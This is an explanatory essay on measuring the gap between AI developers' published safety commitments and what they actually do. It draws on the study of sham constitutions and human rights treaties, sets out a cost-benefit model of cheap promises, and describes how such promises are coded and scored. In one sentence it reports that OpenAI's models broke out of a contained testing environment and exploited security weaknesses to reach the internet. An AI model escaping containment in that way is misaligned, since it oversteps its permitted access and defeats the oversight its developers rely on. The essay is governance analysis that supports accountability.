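# Measuring the gap between stated AI principles and actual developer practice

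## What is measured when principles are compared with practice

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI), and governments that use or regulate it, publish statements about how they will behave. Researchers and watchdog groups try to measure how closely these companies and governments follow their statements. In May 2026 OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, published a policy for sorting its models into risk tiers in areas such as cyberattacks and loss of human control. Nolan and Forlini reported in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (2026) that The Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, found no tiers in the documentation for the next three major releases and accused the company of breaking a California law. OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied.

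Here, a *commitment* is a published statement by a firm or state that it will or will not do something in developing or using AI. *Conduct* is what the firm or state does, disclosed or not. The *compliance gap* is how far an actor's conduct falls short of its own commitments. OpenAI's gap, for example, does not depend on a rival's stricter promise or a critic's view of what OpenAI ought to have promised.

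These definitions are hard to apply to the OpenAI case, partly because it is unclear what the company committed to. By Nolan and Forlini's account, OpenAI undertook to give every new model a tier from one to three in each of four risk categories. In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, however, OpenAI writes that it estimates risks with tiers "where appropriate and practicable". The framework describes three tiers each for cyber offence, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and for loss of control. It describes none for harmful manipulation, which includes election interference and influence campaigns, and calls the company's approach to that category exploratory. The text therefore does not clearly commit OpenAI to the four tiers per model that an evaluator might look for.

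The developer's conduct is uncertain too. A model's documentation can lack a tier because OpenAI never assigned one or because it kept the tier internal. OpenAI did publish assessments of GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 under its older Preparedness Framework, and it gave GPT-6 Astra that framework's highest cyber rating. The Midas Project objects that the Preparedness Framework has no category for loss of control. It does have one for AI self-improvement, which takes up a section of OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), and the newer framework lists self-improvement among the sources of loss of control. A scorer has to decide whether that overlap earns full, partial or no credit, and should do so before looking at the answer.

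### The commitments, from 2018 to 2026

The statements that an evaluator might score have become more specific over time. Google's first AI principle of 2018 was "Be socially beneficial", which gives an evaluator almost nothing to check. An evaluator can check much more in a promise to test a model for a named capability before release.

| Date | Commitment | Who made it | Does it bind? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
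| 2018–2019 | Company ethics principles on themes such as fairness, safety and accountability | Individual firms, among them Google and Microsoft | No |
| 2019 | AI Principles of the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries | 42 governments at the start | No |
| 2021 | Recommendation on the Ethics of AI of UNESCO, the UN's culture and science agency | UNESCO's member states, then 193 | No |
| 2023 | White House voluntary commitments on testing, security and disclosure | Seven US developers in July, eight more firms in September, Apple a year later | No |
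| 2023–2024 | First safety frameworks | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind | Not when they appeared |
| 2024 | Frontier AI Safety Commitments, from the Seoul AI summit | 16 companies at the start | No |
| 2026 | Safety frameworks under California's SB 53 | The largest developers | Yes |

A safety framework is a company's published policy on how it will identify, test for and limit severe risks from its models. Anthropic and OpenAI issued theirs in 2023 and Google DeepMind followed in 2024, according to The AI Downside's *AI Safety Frameworks* (2026). The Seoul signatories then promised to publish such frameworks by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The Seoul commitments are odd to score because they are largely promises to make further commitments, so a firm could keep them to the letter with a framework that promised very little.

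California's SB 53, in force since the start of 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a framework and follow it, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Developers still decide most of the content. "It's totally up to them to choose what the rules are," Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, told Nolan and Forlini. New York and Illinois have also enacted laws that cover safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The compliance gap is therefore now a legal matter for a few firms in a few states, though it remains a matter of reputation for nearly everything else in the table.

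### Sham constitutions and weak ones

Legal scholars faced the same measurement problem long before AI firms had principles. Many dictatorships have constitutions full of rights, and scholars knew that some of these texts were fictions, but nobody had counted them until David Law and Mila Versteeg did so in a 2013 article, *Sham Constitutions*. For each country, they separately scored the rights its constitution promised and the rights its government upheld, then combined the two scores to measure how far the country fell short of its own text.

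Law described the approach in *Uganda at 50 and the problem of "sham constitutions"* (2012), a post on the constitutional law blog I-CONnect. The comparison covered personal integrity rights (such as freedom from torture), civil and political freedoms, and socioeconomic and group rights. Countries that promised a wide range of rights and failed to uphold them scored worst. Those that promised little scored fairly well however they behaved.

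A bad human rights record does not by itself put a country among the worst shams. Busingye Kabumba, a Ugandan constitutional lawyer, had just called his country's 1995 constitution "an elaborate farce", and Law agreed that Uganda's record was bad, particularly on personal integrity. Yet Uganda was not among the 25 worst shams, a list headed by Sudan, with Zimbabwe close behind. A government that announces its repression in advance and then carries it out is keeping its word, so its constitution can hardly be a sham. *Constitutional Variation among Strains of Authoritarianism* (Law and Versteeg, 2014) gives the example of the first Soviet constitution, which openly committed the state to strip people of rights that they used against the socialist revolution.

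Law and Versteeg call a constitution weak, rather than a sham, when the country neither promises much nor delivers much. Albert (2013), in *Constitutional Text and Political Reality in China*, reports that China's constitution was among the 25 worst shams in 1986 but had left that list by 2006 and joined the 25 weakest.

China had not cut back its promises between the two years. It had the same constitution in both, that of 1982, and a 2004 amendment had added a general clause on human rights. But both lists are rankings, so a country can move because others do. *The Problem of Constitutional Rights Inflation* (Chilton and Versteeg, 2025) reports that the average number of rights in national constitutions has more than doubled since the Second World War. A set of rights that looked generous in 1986 may have looked small twenty years later. The change of list, taken alone, is therefore poor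 evidence that the Chinese government became more honest or treated anyone better or worse.

If two AI developers release equally capable models with equally thin testing, but only one has published a detailed framework, only that one has a compliance gap. Ranking firms by the size of their gaps would therefore put the one that published nothing first. The usual remedy is to report the promises and the conduct alongside the gap, so that readers can distinguish a firm that met demanding commitments from one that made none. Separate scores also show *overperformance*, which is doing what one never promised to do, such as inviting outside testers, and which a measure of shortfalls alone would miss.

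Researchers have since extended the method well beyond one article. *The Comparative Constitutional Compliance Database* pairs constitutional rules with data on their implementation for 175 countries from 1900 to 2020. It sorts its indicators into four groups and combines these into an overall figure. Three of the groups cover basic human, civil and political rights, and the fourth covers property together with the rule of law.

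### Three distances that are easy to confuse

People who say that an AI company "falls short" may have any of three comparisons in mind.

People who assess a developer's principles may be comparing the text with an ideal to judge whether its promises are good enough. A critic who believes that every developer should set thresholds for harmful manipulation will mark OpenAI's framework down for lacking them, regardless of what OpenAI does with its models.

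People measuring the gap may be comparing a firm's stated principles with its conduct to see whether it keeps its promises. For example, they might check whether OpenAI assigned the tiers it described. The term "compliance gap" refers only to this difference between promise and conduct, regardless of whether the promise is a good one.

Evaluators may instead compare conduct with results to learn whether keeping a promise helps. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a contained testing environment and exploited security weaknesses to reach the internet. A published loss-of-control tier might have made that less likely. Finding out would require evidence about what risk tiers do, which even a perfect compliance record would not provide.

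Confusing these distances leads to mistakes because they can move in opposite directions. Iowa Public Radio's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (July 2026) reported on an outside review which found that leading AI companies had quietly backed away from some safety protocols. If a firm deletes a promise it is not keeping, its text moves further from the critic's ideal and the compliance gap on that point disappears, even though the firm's conduct has not changed.

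Constitutions provide some large-scale evidence that better-looking texts can accompany worse conduct. Chilton and Versteeg counted how many of 102 possible rights each constitution contained and compared the count with a score for actual respect for human rights, using data from up to 198 countries between 1946 and 2018. An increase from the 10th to the 90th percentile in the number of rights was associated with a human rights score about half a standard deviation lower. They also followed countries after 96 adoptions of a new constitution. Countries whose new text was in the top quarter for number of rights later scored about a third of a standard deviation lower than the others.

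Chilton and Versteeg argue that a long list lets a government choose among rights. It lacks the resources to fulfil every right at once, rights conflict, and a leader can cite one to override another. They describe how Vladimir Putin's government in Russia, whose 1993 constitution is among the longer ones, invoked religious freedom and the protection of children and families against free speech. They concede that they cannot prove causation, since no natural experiment assigns rights to countries at random. Even as a correlation, the result is a reason to be wary of grading AI principles by how many values they mention.

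### Where the comparison with constitutions breaks down

Constitutions and safety frameworks are alike in the ways that make measurement possible. Both are public texts in which a powerful actor promises to restrain itself, and both require some actions and prohibit others. Outside enforcement is often weak. Law and Versteeg note that no domestic or international mechanism stops authoritarian states from making empty promises, and much the same could have been said of AI developers until 2026. In both settings, a researcher can score the text without knowing how the actor behaved, then score the behavior and compare the two.

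The comparison between AI principles and constitutions fails first on amendment. Constitutions are typically harder to change than ordinary laws, which is much of their value, but a firm can rewrite its principles overnight. In February 2025 Google dropped the 2018 pledge in its AI principles not to pursue AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. OpenAI states in its framework that it will update the document as its "processes and regulatory requirements change". The clause is reasonable for a technology that changes this fast, but it lets OpenAI revise the text to fit its practice, when the point of a constitution is to constrain practice. SB 53 adds some friction by requiring a developer that materially changes its framework to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, but it doesn't prevent the change.

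Every score needs a date, because developers can revise their principles. A fair evaluation compares a developer's conduct on a given day with the version of its principles in force that day, which requires saved copies of old versions. A deleted promise needs its own entry, because otherwise the deletion could narrow the measured gap without any change in conduct.

Studies of AI developers also have far fewer cases than studies of states. Chilton and Versteeg had data on nearly two hundred countries over seven decades. Sixteen companies initially signed at Seoul, and even fewer firms build the most capable models. With so few cases, one company's change of policy can shift an average, and statistical tests that work for countries have little data to work with. Findings about AI developers tend to concern particular firms, so claims about what "the industry" does with its promises need more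 caution than equivalent claims about states.

The most serious difference is in the evidence available. Governments often fail to hide torture and censorship because victims, relatives, exiled journalists and foreign diplomats talk. Human rights scholars can combine several of these outside accounts. The score that Chilton and Versteeg use does this to estimate a *latent trait*, a quality that researchers cannot observe directly and must infer from several imperfect indicators. When an AI developer skips a safety test, there is no victim who knows about it. The test would have run on the company's own machines, and the usual public record of it is a system card, the report that the company writes when it releases a model. The Midas Project built its case on OpenAI's system cards, so it could have identified fewer omissions if OpenAI had published less.

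## Why firms and states publish commitments that cost them little

A developer that promises to run a safety test on its own machines and then skips it is unlikely to be caught. A simple model shows how much weight readers should give such a promise.

Let B be the benefit an actor gets from publishing a commitment, such as public goodwill or a regulator's patience. Let p be the chance that outsiders catch a breach, and L the loss if they do. An actor that doesn't intend to keep its word expects to lose pL, so it publishes when B is greater than pL. A sincere actor never risks L but bears the cost of keeping its word, so it publishes when B is greater than that cost. A *cheap commitment* is one for which pL is small, so an insincere actor can publish it with little expected loss.

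Suppose that B is 10, L is 50 and keeping the promise costs 6, in whatever unit one likes.

| Chance of being caught (p) | Expected loss from breaking (pL) | Insincere actor's net gain | Sincere actor's net gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 5 | 10 − 5 = 5 | 10 − 6 = 4 |
| 0.3 | 15 | 10 − 15 = −5 | 10 − 6 = 4 |

At p = 0.1 both actors publish, so an observer who thought that half of all firms were sincere should still think so after reading the promise. At p = 0.3 only the sincere actor publishes, so the observer can infer that a firm that made the promise is sincere. The insincere actor's choice changes at p = 0.2, where pL equals B.

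At p = 0.1 the insincere actor also does slightly better than the sincere one. A firm that cared only about its payoff would break the promise if p were below 0.12, where pL equals the keeping cost of 6, and keep it if p were higher. Empty promises can come from inability as well as bad faith. The firms that still publish and break promises when p is between 0.12 and 0.2 are those for which keeping them would cost more than 6, perhaps because they lack the staff or the technique.

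The model's weakness is that it treats B as fixed. If readers knew that half the promises were empty, they ought to give each one half as much credit, which would cut B from 10 to 5. The sincere actor would then stop publishing, and readers who noticed that only insincere actors remained would give no credit at all. By this logic, obvious shams should disappear. A co-editor of a book on authoritarian constitutions asked on Cambridge University Press's blog how an obvious sham can generate any legitimacy, and why Bashar al-Assad's Syria bothered to pass a new constitution in 2012.

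### What governments gain from signing treaties

Human rights treaties are the best-studied case of promises with weak enforcement. In *Do Human Rights Treaties Make a Difference?*, Hathaway (2002) collected data on 166 nations over nearly forty years, covering genocide, torture, fair trials, civil liberties and women's representation in politics. She first compared countries that had ratified a treaty with those that had not. On a scale from 1 (little or no torture) to 5 (rampant torture), countries that had ratified the UN Convention against Torture averaged 2.70, and those that had not averaged 2.76. Ratifiers did clearly better on civil liberties. But countries that had ratified the American and African treaties against torture had worse torture scores than other members of the same regional organisations.

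Such comparisons don't separate a treaty's effect from differences between the countries that join it and those that don't. Hathaway therefore controlled for democracy, wealth, war, population and each country's record the year before. With these controls, no treaty was reliably associated with better practice, and several were associated with worse practice. Full democracies were a partial exception, since those that ratified had better records than expected on genocide and women's representation, but worse records on torture.

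Her explanation is close to the model. Ratifying demands little of a government and can relieve pressure for harder changes, and when hardly anyone monitors what governments do afterwards, they get rewarded for the position they take. She doesn't conclude that treaties make governments worse, because countries with bad records may be keener to ratify, or outsiders may learn more about abuses in countries that have ratified.

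The torture convention has an optional clause, Article 21, that lets other states file complaints. Accepting it doesn't change a country's promise not to torture, but it raises the chance of an accusation. She found that countries that accepted the clause had an average torture score of 2.06, compared with 2.85 for those that did not, and that the worse a country's record, the less likely it was to accept. This is roughly the split we should expect between sincere and insincere actors as p rises.

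Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui (2005), in *Human Rights in a Globalizing World*, followed 153 states from 1976 to 1999. They scored each state every year on murder, torture, disappearances and political imprisonment, and counted how many of six core UN treaties it had ratified. After allowing for past repression, wealth, trade, democracy and population, they found that states with more ratifications repressed more. Guatemala had ratified all six treaties by 1992, and its abuses reached an extreme in 1994 and 1995. When the analysis allowed for differences between years, the association halved and was no longer statistically significant, so the data are better evidence that ratification didn't help than that it did harm.

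They also asked whether ratification merely attracted scrutiny. For 15 randomly chosen states, they compared US State Department reports from three years before the state ratified the torture convention with reports from three years after, and found no systematic increase in coverage of torture. A window that short could miss a slow tightening of standards, and when Fariss later corrected for such a tightening, the treaty finding reversed.

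None of this settles who supplies the benefit, but domestic audiences seem a more likely source than foreign governments. The Monkey Cage (2010), a political science blog, relayed an objection from Beth Simmons and others that Western states have no good reason to reward such plain insincerity, and that there is no evidence authoritarian signatories get anything for it.

Vreeland, in *Political Institutions and Human Rights* (2008), looked for such an audience in 119 dictatorships between 1985 and 1996. Dictatorships with several legal parties tortured more, averaging 3.1 on Hathaway's scale, compared with 2.8 for the others. They were also more than twice as likely to sign the torture convention in any given year. After Vreeland controlled for multiple parties, the level of torture no longer clearly predicted whether a dictatorship signed.

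Vreeland explains both facts by the way power is shared. In a one-party or no-party state, fear keeps most people in line, so the regime needs to torture fewer of them, and signing a treaty against torture would send the wrong message. Where parties are legal, the limits of dissent are vague, so more people overstep them and the regime tortures more. Party leaders also press for concessions, and signing the treaty is one of the easiest to grant, especially without the optional clauses. Of the 122 dictatorships he observed from 1984 to 1996, 46 signed the convention and 38 ratified it, but only five accepted both Article 21 and Article 22, which allows complaints by individuals.

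Some signatories of the UN Convention against Torture underestimated the consequences. Augusto Pinochet legalised political parties in Chile in 1987, signed the convention that year and ratified it in 1988. His government never accepted the two optional articles that allow complaints against a state, but a decade later British and Spanish courts used the convention's extradition provisions to hold him.

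Hollyer and Rosendorff (2011), in *Why Do Authoritarian Regimes Sign the Convention Against Torture?*, offer a rival account based on that danger. A dictator who signs and keeps torturing risks punishment if he ever loses power, so doing both openly signals to the opposition that he expects to stay. On this view the visible breach is itself a source of B, which the simple model does not allow for. Hollyer and Rosendorff report that heavier torturers were more likely to sign the following year, and that regimes which signed lasted longer and met less opposition. The survival figures don't settle which account is right, though, because a concession that placated party leaders would also have reduced opposition.

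Powell and Staton (2009), in *Domestic Judicial Institutions and Human Rights Treaty Violations*, model joining a treaty and violating it as linked choices whose outcome depends on how effective a country's own courts are. Even without international enforcement, a government that breaks a treaty can face consequences if victims can sue in that country.

### Decoupling, deliberate and otherwise

All of these accounts depend on somebody weighing the promise against the consequences of breaking it, and a large organisation may have nobody who does this.

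Sociologists use the word *decoupling* for adopting a formal policy while daily work goes on unchanged. Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui borrowed the idea from research on organisations that began with Meyer and Rowan in 1977. An organisation depends on the approval of outsiders, who judge it partly by whether it has the departments and procedures they expect. Those procedures often get in the way of the work, so many organisations keep them on paper, let staff work as they see fit and hold only token inspections. They report activity instead of results, as when a hospital reports how many patients it treated but not how many it cured. This can happen without anyone lying, as long as managers and staff assume good faith in one another and don't look too closely.

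Crilly, Zollo and Hansen (2012), in *Faking It or Muddling Through?*, studied 17 multinational corporations through 359 interviews with people inside and outside them. Firms under identical pressure decoupled policy from practice in different ways and for different reasons. When local units responded without coordinating across the firm, the gap was sometimes intended and sometimes not. The study was not about AI, but an unintended gap could easily arise at an AI developer if its policy staff write a safety framework, its engineers work to a release date, and no one is responsible for checking the engineers' work against the framework.

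Even a large, well-documented compliance gap does not prove that the firm meant to deceive. The cause of the gap also affects the remedy, because a heavier penalty is more likely to deter a firm that is faking its commitment than to fix one whose departments don't talk to each other.

A second kind of decoupling can occur even when an organisation follows its policy, so measuring compliance would not detect it. Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, distinguish a gap between policy and practice, where the organisation doesn't carry out its policy, from a gap between means and ends, where it carries out the policy to no effect. They argue that the means–ends gap has become more common and more consequential as outsiders press organisations to show that they do what their policies prescribe. It tends to occur where it is hard to tell whether the means serve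 the end. They say its consequences include increasingly complicated internal structures, permanent reform and the diversion of resources from the organisation's main goals.

A developer might run every test in its framework and publish every result, but still have chosen tests that cannot detect the danger. This is likely in AI safety because it is often unclear how a given test relates to a given harm. An evaluator who rewards firms for completing the listed steps may even encourage this, by giving them more reason to complete the steps than to achieve their purpose.

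### Candid texts and sham texts

Some repressive governments decline to make empty promises, even though such promises seem easy to make. Law and Versteeg compared the constitutions of democracies, monarchies, military regimes and civilian or party-based dictatorships between 1981 and 2008. Civilian dictatorships were more likely than monarchies or military regimes to have sham constitutions and less likely to have candid ones, even after controlling for factors such as economic development, region and civil war. Saudi Arabia's candid constitution, for example, requires the media to "employ courteous language" and follow state regulations.

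Law and Versteeg explain the pattern by what each kind of regime needs. A monarchy can rely on tradition and a military regime on force, so neither depends as much on looking attractive to its citizens or to foreigners. A civilian dictatorship has less of both, so it relies more on approval. A text that describes who really holds power is also useful to a regime, because it helps members settle disputes and reminds everyone else of the consequences of dissent. A sham text loses those advantages and gives the opposition shared grievances to organise around.

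By analogy, the AI firms most likely to make sham commitments would be those that depend most on outside approval. They might sell to cautious customers such as hospitals and banks, compete for researchers who worry about the technology, or ask legislators to trust them. A firm with a secure income, a controlling founder and few such audiences has little need to make promises. This is only a guess, because there are too few AI firms to test it statistically.

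It also works better for single promises than for whole companies. OpenAI is candid when its framework describes the company's approach to harmful manipulation as exploratory, since nobody could later accuse it of breaking a firm promise on the subject. It could face that accusation over the tiers it describes for cyber offence. Google became more candid on one point when it dropped its pledge about weapons and surveillance. A company that says nothing on a subject is harder to classify, because readers can't learn what to expect from its silence, as they can from the Saudi text.

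### The ethics-washing charge

Critics of the industry use the term *ethics washing* for publishing ethical principles to look responsible while avoiding burdensome rules or changes. The accusation concerns motive, so in the model it is a claim about where B comes from.

Critics most often say that firms make such commitments to avoid regulation. The companies that signed the White House commitments of July 2023 openly intended them to last only until regulations covering substantially the same issues came into force. The companies had a reason to sign whether or not they meant to comply, because legislators who believe an industry is restraining itself have less reason to act. Governments can gain too. *Symbolic pressures and the subtle dynamics of the institutional game* (Ramoglou and colleagues) argues that policymakers sometimes promote a practice while silently expecting organisations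 to adopt it only for show. The argument is theoretical and does not establish that any AI summit or pledge worked this way, but it does explain why obvious shams survive, since an audience that wants only the appearance of action will not object to an empty promise.

The promises had limited success in holding off legislation. California's SB 53 took effect about two and a half years after the first companies signed the White House commitments. But voluntary frameworks may have shaped the law, which largely kept the existing arrangement by letting developers choose most of their own rules.

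Firms also publish commitments for their own staff. Google published its 2018 principles, including the pledge on weapons, soon after thousands of its employees had protested against its work on a Pentagon project to analyse drone footage. This resembles the dictatorships Vreeland studied, where an organised group inside the institution wanted a concession and the leadership granted one in writing. Unlike those groups, Google's employees could resign and take scarce skills with them, so Google had much to gain from satisfying them.

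The argument is more speculative for customers. A bank choosing between two models can compare their prices and try them on its own documents, but it cannot see whether the developer ran a promised test for loss of control. A published framework may still reassure the bank's lawyers, and it would reassure them just as much if the developer didn't follow it.

Evidence that a promise benefited a firm, however much of it there is, cannot show whether the firm meant the promise. A sincere firm also prefers light regulation, loyal staff and satisfied customers, and B was 10 for both actors in the worked example. The useful evidence concerns p, L and the cost of keeping the promise.

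The record of 2025 and 2026 is awkward for both sides. Google's deletion of its weapons pledge suggests that the pledge had come to cost the company something, since an actor has no reason to withdraw a promise that costs nothing to leave standing. The same reasoning applies to the retreat from safety protocols that an outside review described in July 2026, although both withdrawals look at first like proof that the promises were worthless. In the model, withdrawal makes sense only when B has fallen below both the cost of keeping the promise and the expected loss from breaking it. Google may have found the pledge more expensive to keep as military demand for AI grew, or less useful because employees had less leverage than in 2018. Firms that quietly leave a broken promise in place give stronger support to the ethics-washing charge.

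Companies wrote the first frameworks before any law required them, and at least some of the people involved presumably meant what they wrote. Defenders of early commitments can also point to the Seoul pledges and California's law, which came later and look like a norm spreading from volunteers to everyone else. But the pledges and the law would look the same if the industry had been drafting its own regulation.

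The more concrete benefit is that a promise gives critics something to cite. Hathaway suggests that ratification may help over the long run by giving activists a public commitment to point to. This idea is central to what Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui call the paradox of empty promises, in which governments sign for show, but their signatures add legitimacy to norms that campaigners then use against them. They found that states whose citizens belonged to more international non-governmental organisations had better records on repression, even after allowing for differences between years. But they expected those links to help whether or not a state had ratified, so the result is better evidence that campaigners help than that a government's own signature does.

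The dispute over OpenAI's risk tiers is a more direct example. The Midas Project could only accuse OpenAI of omitting tiers because OpenAI had published a document that described them. The model doesn't cover whether such accusations change what a developer does.

### What an evaluator should see if promises are cheap

If pL is low, promises should carry little information, and firms that publish demanding commitments should behave no better on average than firms that publish weak ones. Clear evidence that firms with more demanding commitments behave better would count against the view that promises carry little information. It would not show that the promises caused the better behavior, since careful firms may also promise more.

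Firms can also be expected to sign general statements readily and resist whatever raises p. For an AI developer, the equivalent of Article 21 is a right for outsiders to inspect, such as access for independent testers, audits with published results, or protection for employees who report a breach. An industry in which nearly everyone endorses safety testing and few accept inspection would resemble Vreeland's dictatorships, which gave 46 signatures and five acceptances. However, a sincere firm may also refuse inspectors to protect trade secrets, so refusal alone does not prove insincerity.

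A firm should keep promises that outsiders can easily check, such as publishing a report by a set date, more often than promises they can't easily check, such as testing its AI systems thoroughly. When exposure becomes more likely or more damaging, as it does once a law penalises breaches, the model predicts that insincere firms will either start complying or rewrite their commitments. Vaguer wording and deletions should therefore cluster around new laws and new scrutiny. Firms should make most of their new promises when B is high, such as around a summit or when a bill is threatened.

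The last prediction is a problem for anyone who measures compliance. An evaluator working from public evidence finds breaches in much the same way as everyone else, so when p is low, the evaluator is likely to miss them too. A promise about internal testing may therefore show a small measured gap for the same reason that developers risk little by breaking it.

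## Turning a published text into promises that can be scored

An evaluator can't look for breaches without a list of what the developer promised. It is safest to finish that list before looking at conduct, because someone who knows that a firm skipped a test may read its vague sentences too strictly. Social scientists call this work coding. A *coder* is a person or program that assigns scores under written rules. An *indicator* is one narrow question, derived from a commitment, that a coder can answer from evidence. A *de jure score* is a number for how firmly, if at all, a text promises something.

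### How scholars code constitutions

The Comparative Constitutions Project records the contents of written constitutions in most independent states since 1789. According to its *Research Design*, researchers first built a chronology of constitutional events in every country and then began collecting the texts. They also had to decide which documents counted as constitutions. The United Kingdom, for example, has no single written constitution, so the project codes a set of statutes, following a definition from University College London's Constitution Unit.

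According to the Comparative Constitutions Project's *Cataloging the Contents of Constitutions*, two students independently code each text by answering a survey of more than 650 questions. They must cite the article behind every answer, and they can choose "other" or "not specified" when the set answers don't fit. A third person, the reconciler, checks both sets of answers for errors and settles any disagreements. Coders who are unsure how to interpret a provision ask the project's leaders on a message board, and later coders treat its archive as precedent.

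The two coders work separately because a student who could see a colleague's answer would tend to accept it. That would hide disagreements between the coders, which are the project's best sign that a provision is unclear.

An evaluator of AI developers can copy all of this except the questionnaire. The project uses the same questions for every constitution, which makes countries comparable. A compliance gap concerns an actor's own promises, so some indicators have to come from each developer's own text. Otherwise, the coder will miss any promise that the questionnaire's designers didn't think of.

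### From a document to a list of promises

AI developers spread their promises across more places than governments do. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, explains in its safety framework, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), that it handles legal requirements such as those of SB 53 in separate documents and sets out its safety goals in a roadmap. Its chief executive also makes promises. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that Anthropic has voluntarily committed to hosting embedded evaluators with employee-like access and hopes to formalise further voluntary steps over time. The essay also announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models, as Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

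The promise about evaluators is a published statement of what the firm will do, so it belongs on the list even though it appears in an essay. The pause is conduct, but a promise to continue it until some condition is met would be a separate entry.

Some researchers prefer a narrower rule. For *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a SaferAI study, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025, revised 2026) read only the frameworks themselves. They reasoned that a research paper may describe something a company did once, and that counting every document would favour large firms that publish more. This rule leaves out promises made elsewhere. The study also found that six companies had broken their promise at Seoul to publish a framework, although they had no framework to code.

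The coder next records the text's version, effective date and retrieval date, and saves a copy. The Children in Constitutions project's *Coding Proceedings* (2025), which covers the constitutions of 193 countries, gives 1 December 2022 as the date its researchers searched the texts.

The next step is to split the text into individual promises. A single numbered item in Anthropic's policy, on reports of noncompliance by staff, contains at least seven, including promises to accept anonymous reports, investigate promptly, update the board every quarter and protect reporters from retaliation. If a report is substantiated and involves a material safety risk, Anthropic writes, "we will promptly notify the Board and we may provide public notice". Anthropic firmly promises to notify the board, which outsiders can't observe, but doesn't commit to notifying the public. A single score for the whole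 item would hide that difference, so each promise needs its own row stating who promises what, to whom and under which condition.

Firmness comes next. A simple scale, made up here for illustration, has three grades.

| Grade | Kind of wording | Example from Anthropic's version 3.4 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | A definite undertaking | The company "will publish a Risk Report every 3-6 months" |
| 0.5 | An undertaking to try, or an option left open | It "will strive" not to lower its roadmap goals just because it can't meet them |
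| 0 | A hope or a recommendation | It "aspire[s]" to advance its recommendations for the whole industry |

Searching for the word "will" would give the first two examples the same grade. Mechanical rules like this are easy to repeat but often measure the wrong thing.

The coder also has to decide whether a promise applies to the actor. For example, Anthropic promises to get an outside review whenever a risk report covers a highly capable model and omits information that a safety researcher would consider important. If a report omits nothing important, the promise doesn't require a review. Marking it as kept would be *vacuous fulfilment*, which is credit for keeping a promise that doesn't apply. The coder should instead mark it "not applicable" and leave it out of the total.

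### One clause, two scores

A conditional promise in section 3.1 of Anthropic's policy shows how much scoring depends on the coder. Anthropic promises to publish a risk analysis of a model it uses internally but hasn't released "within 30 days of determining" that two conditions are met. The first is that the model could pose risks from automated research or from misalignment in high-stakes settings (roughly, an AI system with the wrong goals in a position to do serious sabotage). The second is that those risks significantly exceed the risks of every model the company has already analysed publicly.

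Two careful coders might score this clause as follows, with each field worth up to 1.

| Field | Literal reading | Score | Sceptical reading | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Firmness | Anthropic "will publish" | 1 | It will publish only after a determination that it need not make by any date | 0.5 |
| Trigger | Two named kinds of risk and a comparison, though "significantly" has no definition | 0.5 | The company's private judgement | 0 |
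| Deadline | 30 days | 1 | 30 days from a date that outsiders don't know | 0.5 |
| Verifiability | Anyone can see an analysis if one appears | 0.5 | If none appears, outsiders can't tell a breach from a trigger that never occurred | 0 |
| Average | | 75% | | 25% |

Both readings are defensible. They differ mostly because Anthropic decides in private when the time period starts, and the sceptical coder deducts for this in every row. A written rule to deduct for a hidden trigger only under verifiability would raise the sceptical score to 62.5% and leave the literal score at 75%.

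The remaining disagreement is over what "verifiable" means. Anthropic promises to discuss, in each regular risk report, decisions to deploy such models internally between reports, and to commission a roughly annual third-party review of whether it followed its main procedures. A reviewer with inside access might be able to date the determination even if the public can't, so the rules should specify who must be able to check a promise for it to count as verifiable. The promise to publish a risk report every three to six months avoids these problems because anyone can check it against the publication dates.

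### SaferAI's grades for twelve frameworks

Stelling and colleagues carried out the most detailed published coding of safety frameworks. They scored the twelve companies that had published one after the Seoul summit on 65 weighted criteria, drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the process.

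Each criterion gets 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100%. A framework gets 0% if it doesn't mention the practice, 25% if it partially addresses it with sparse detail, and 75% if it addresses it in substantial detail. Discretionary language such as "we may consider" scores lower than "we will", because a framework is meant to let outsiders examine a company's plans before a risk materialises. For some criteria, a company can make up for weaker wording with independent audits.

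| Company | Identification | Analysis | Treatment | Governance | Overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% | 33% |
| G42 | 17% | 18% | 24% | 38% | 24% |
| Meta | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 7% | 13% | 28% | 25% | 18% |
| Amazon | 11% | 16% | 23% | 21% | 18% |
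| xAI | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% | 16% |
| NVIDIA | 14% | 11% | 14% | 23% | 16% |
| Magic | 12% | 14% | 8% | 10% | 11% |
| Naver | 7% | 7% | 8% | 18% | 10% |
| Cohere | 7% | 5% | 12% | 7% | 8% |
| Median | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% | 18% |
| Best of each combined | 47% | 39% | 54% | 75% | 54% |

Stelling and colleagues calculated the bottom row by taking the highest score any company achieved on each criterion and averaging those scores with the usual weights. For example, if one firm scored 50% and 0% on two equally weighted criteria and another scored 0% and 50%, each would average 25%, but the combined figure would be 50%. No single company has written a framework that scores 54%, but every part of it already appears in some company's published framework, which makes it harder to argue that such promises are impractical.

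The low scores have some common causes. Almost no company commits to looking for kinds of risk that nobody has yet identified. All twelve companies score below 25% on stating how much risk they would accept, often because they use words such as "severe" without a measurable condition. Seven score zero on involving internal auditors.

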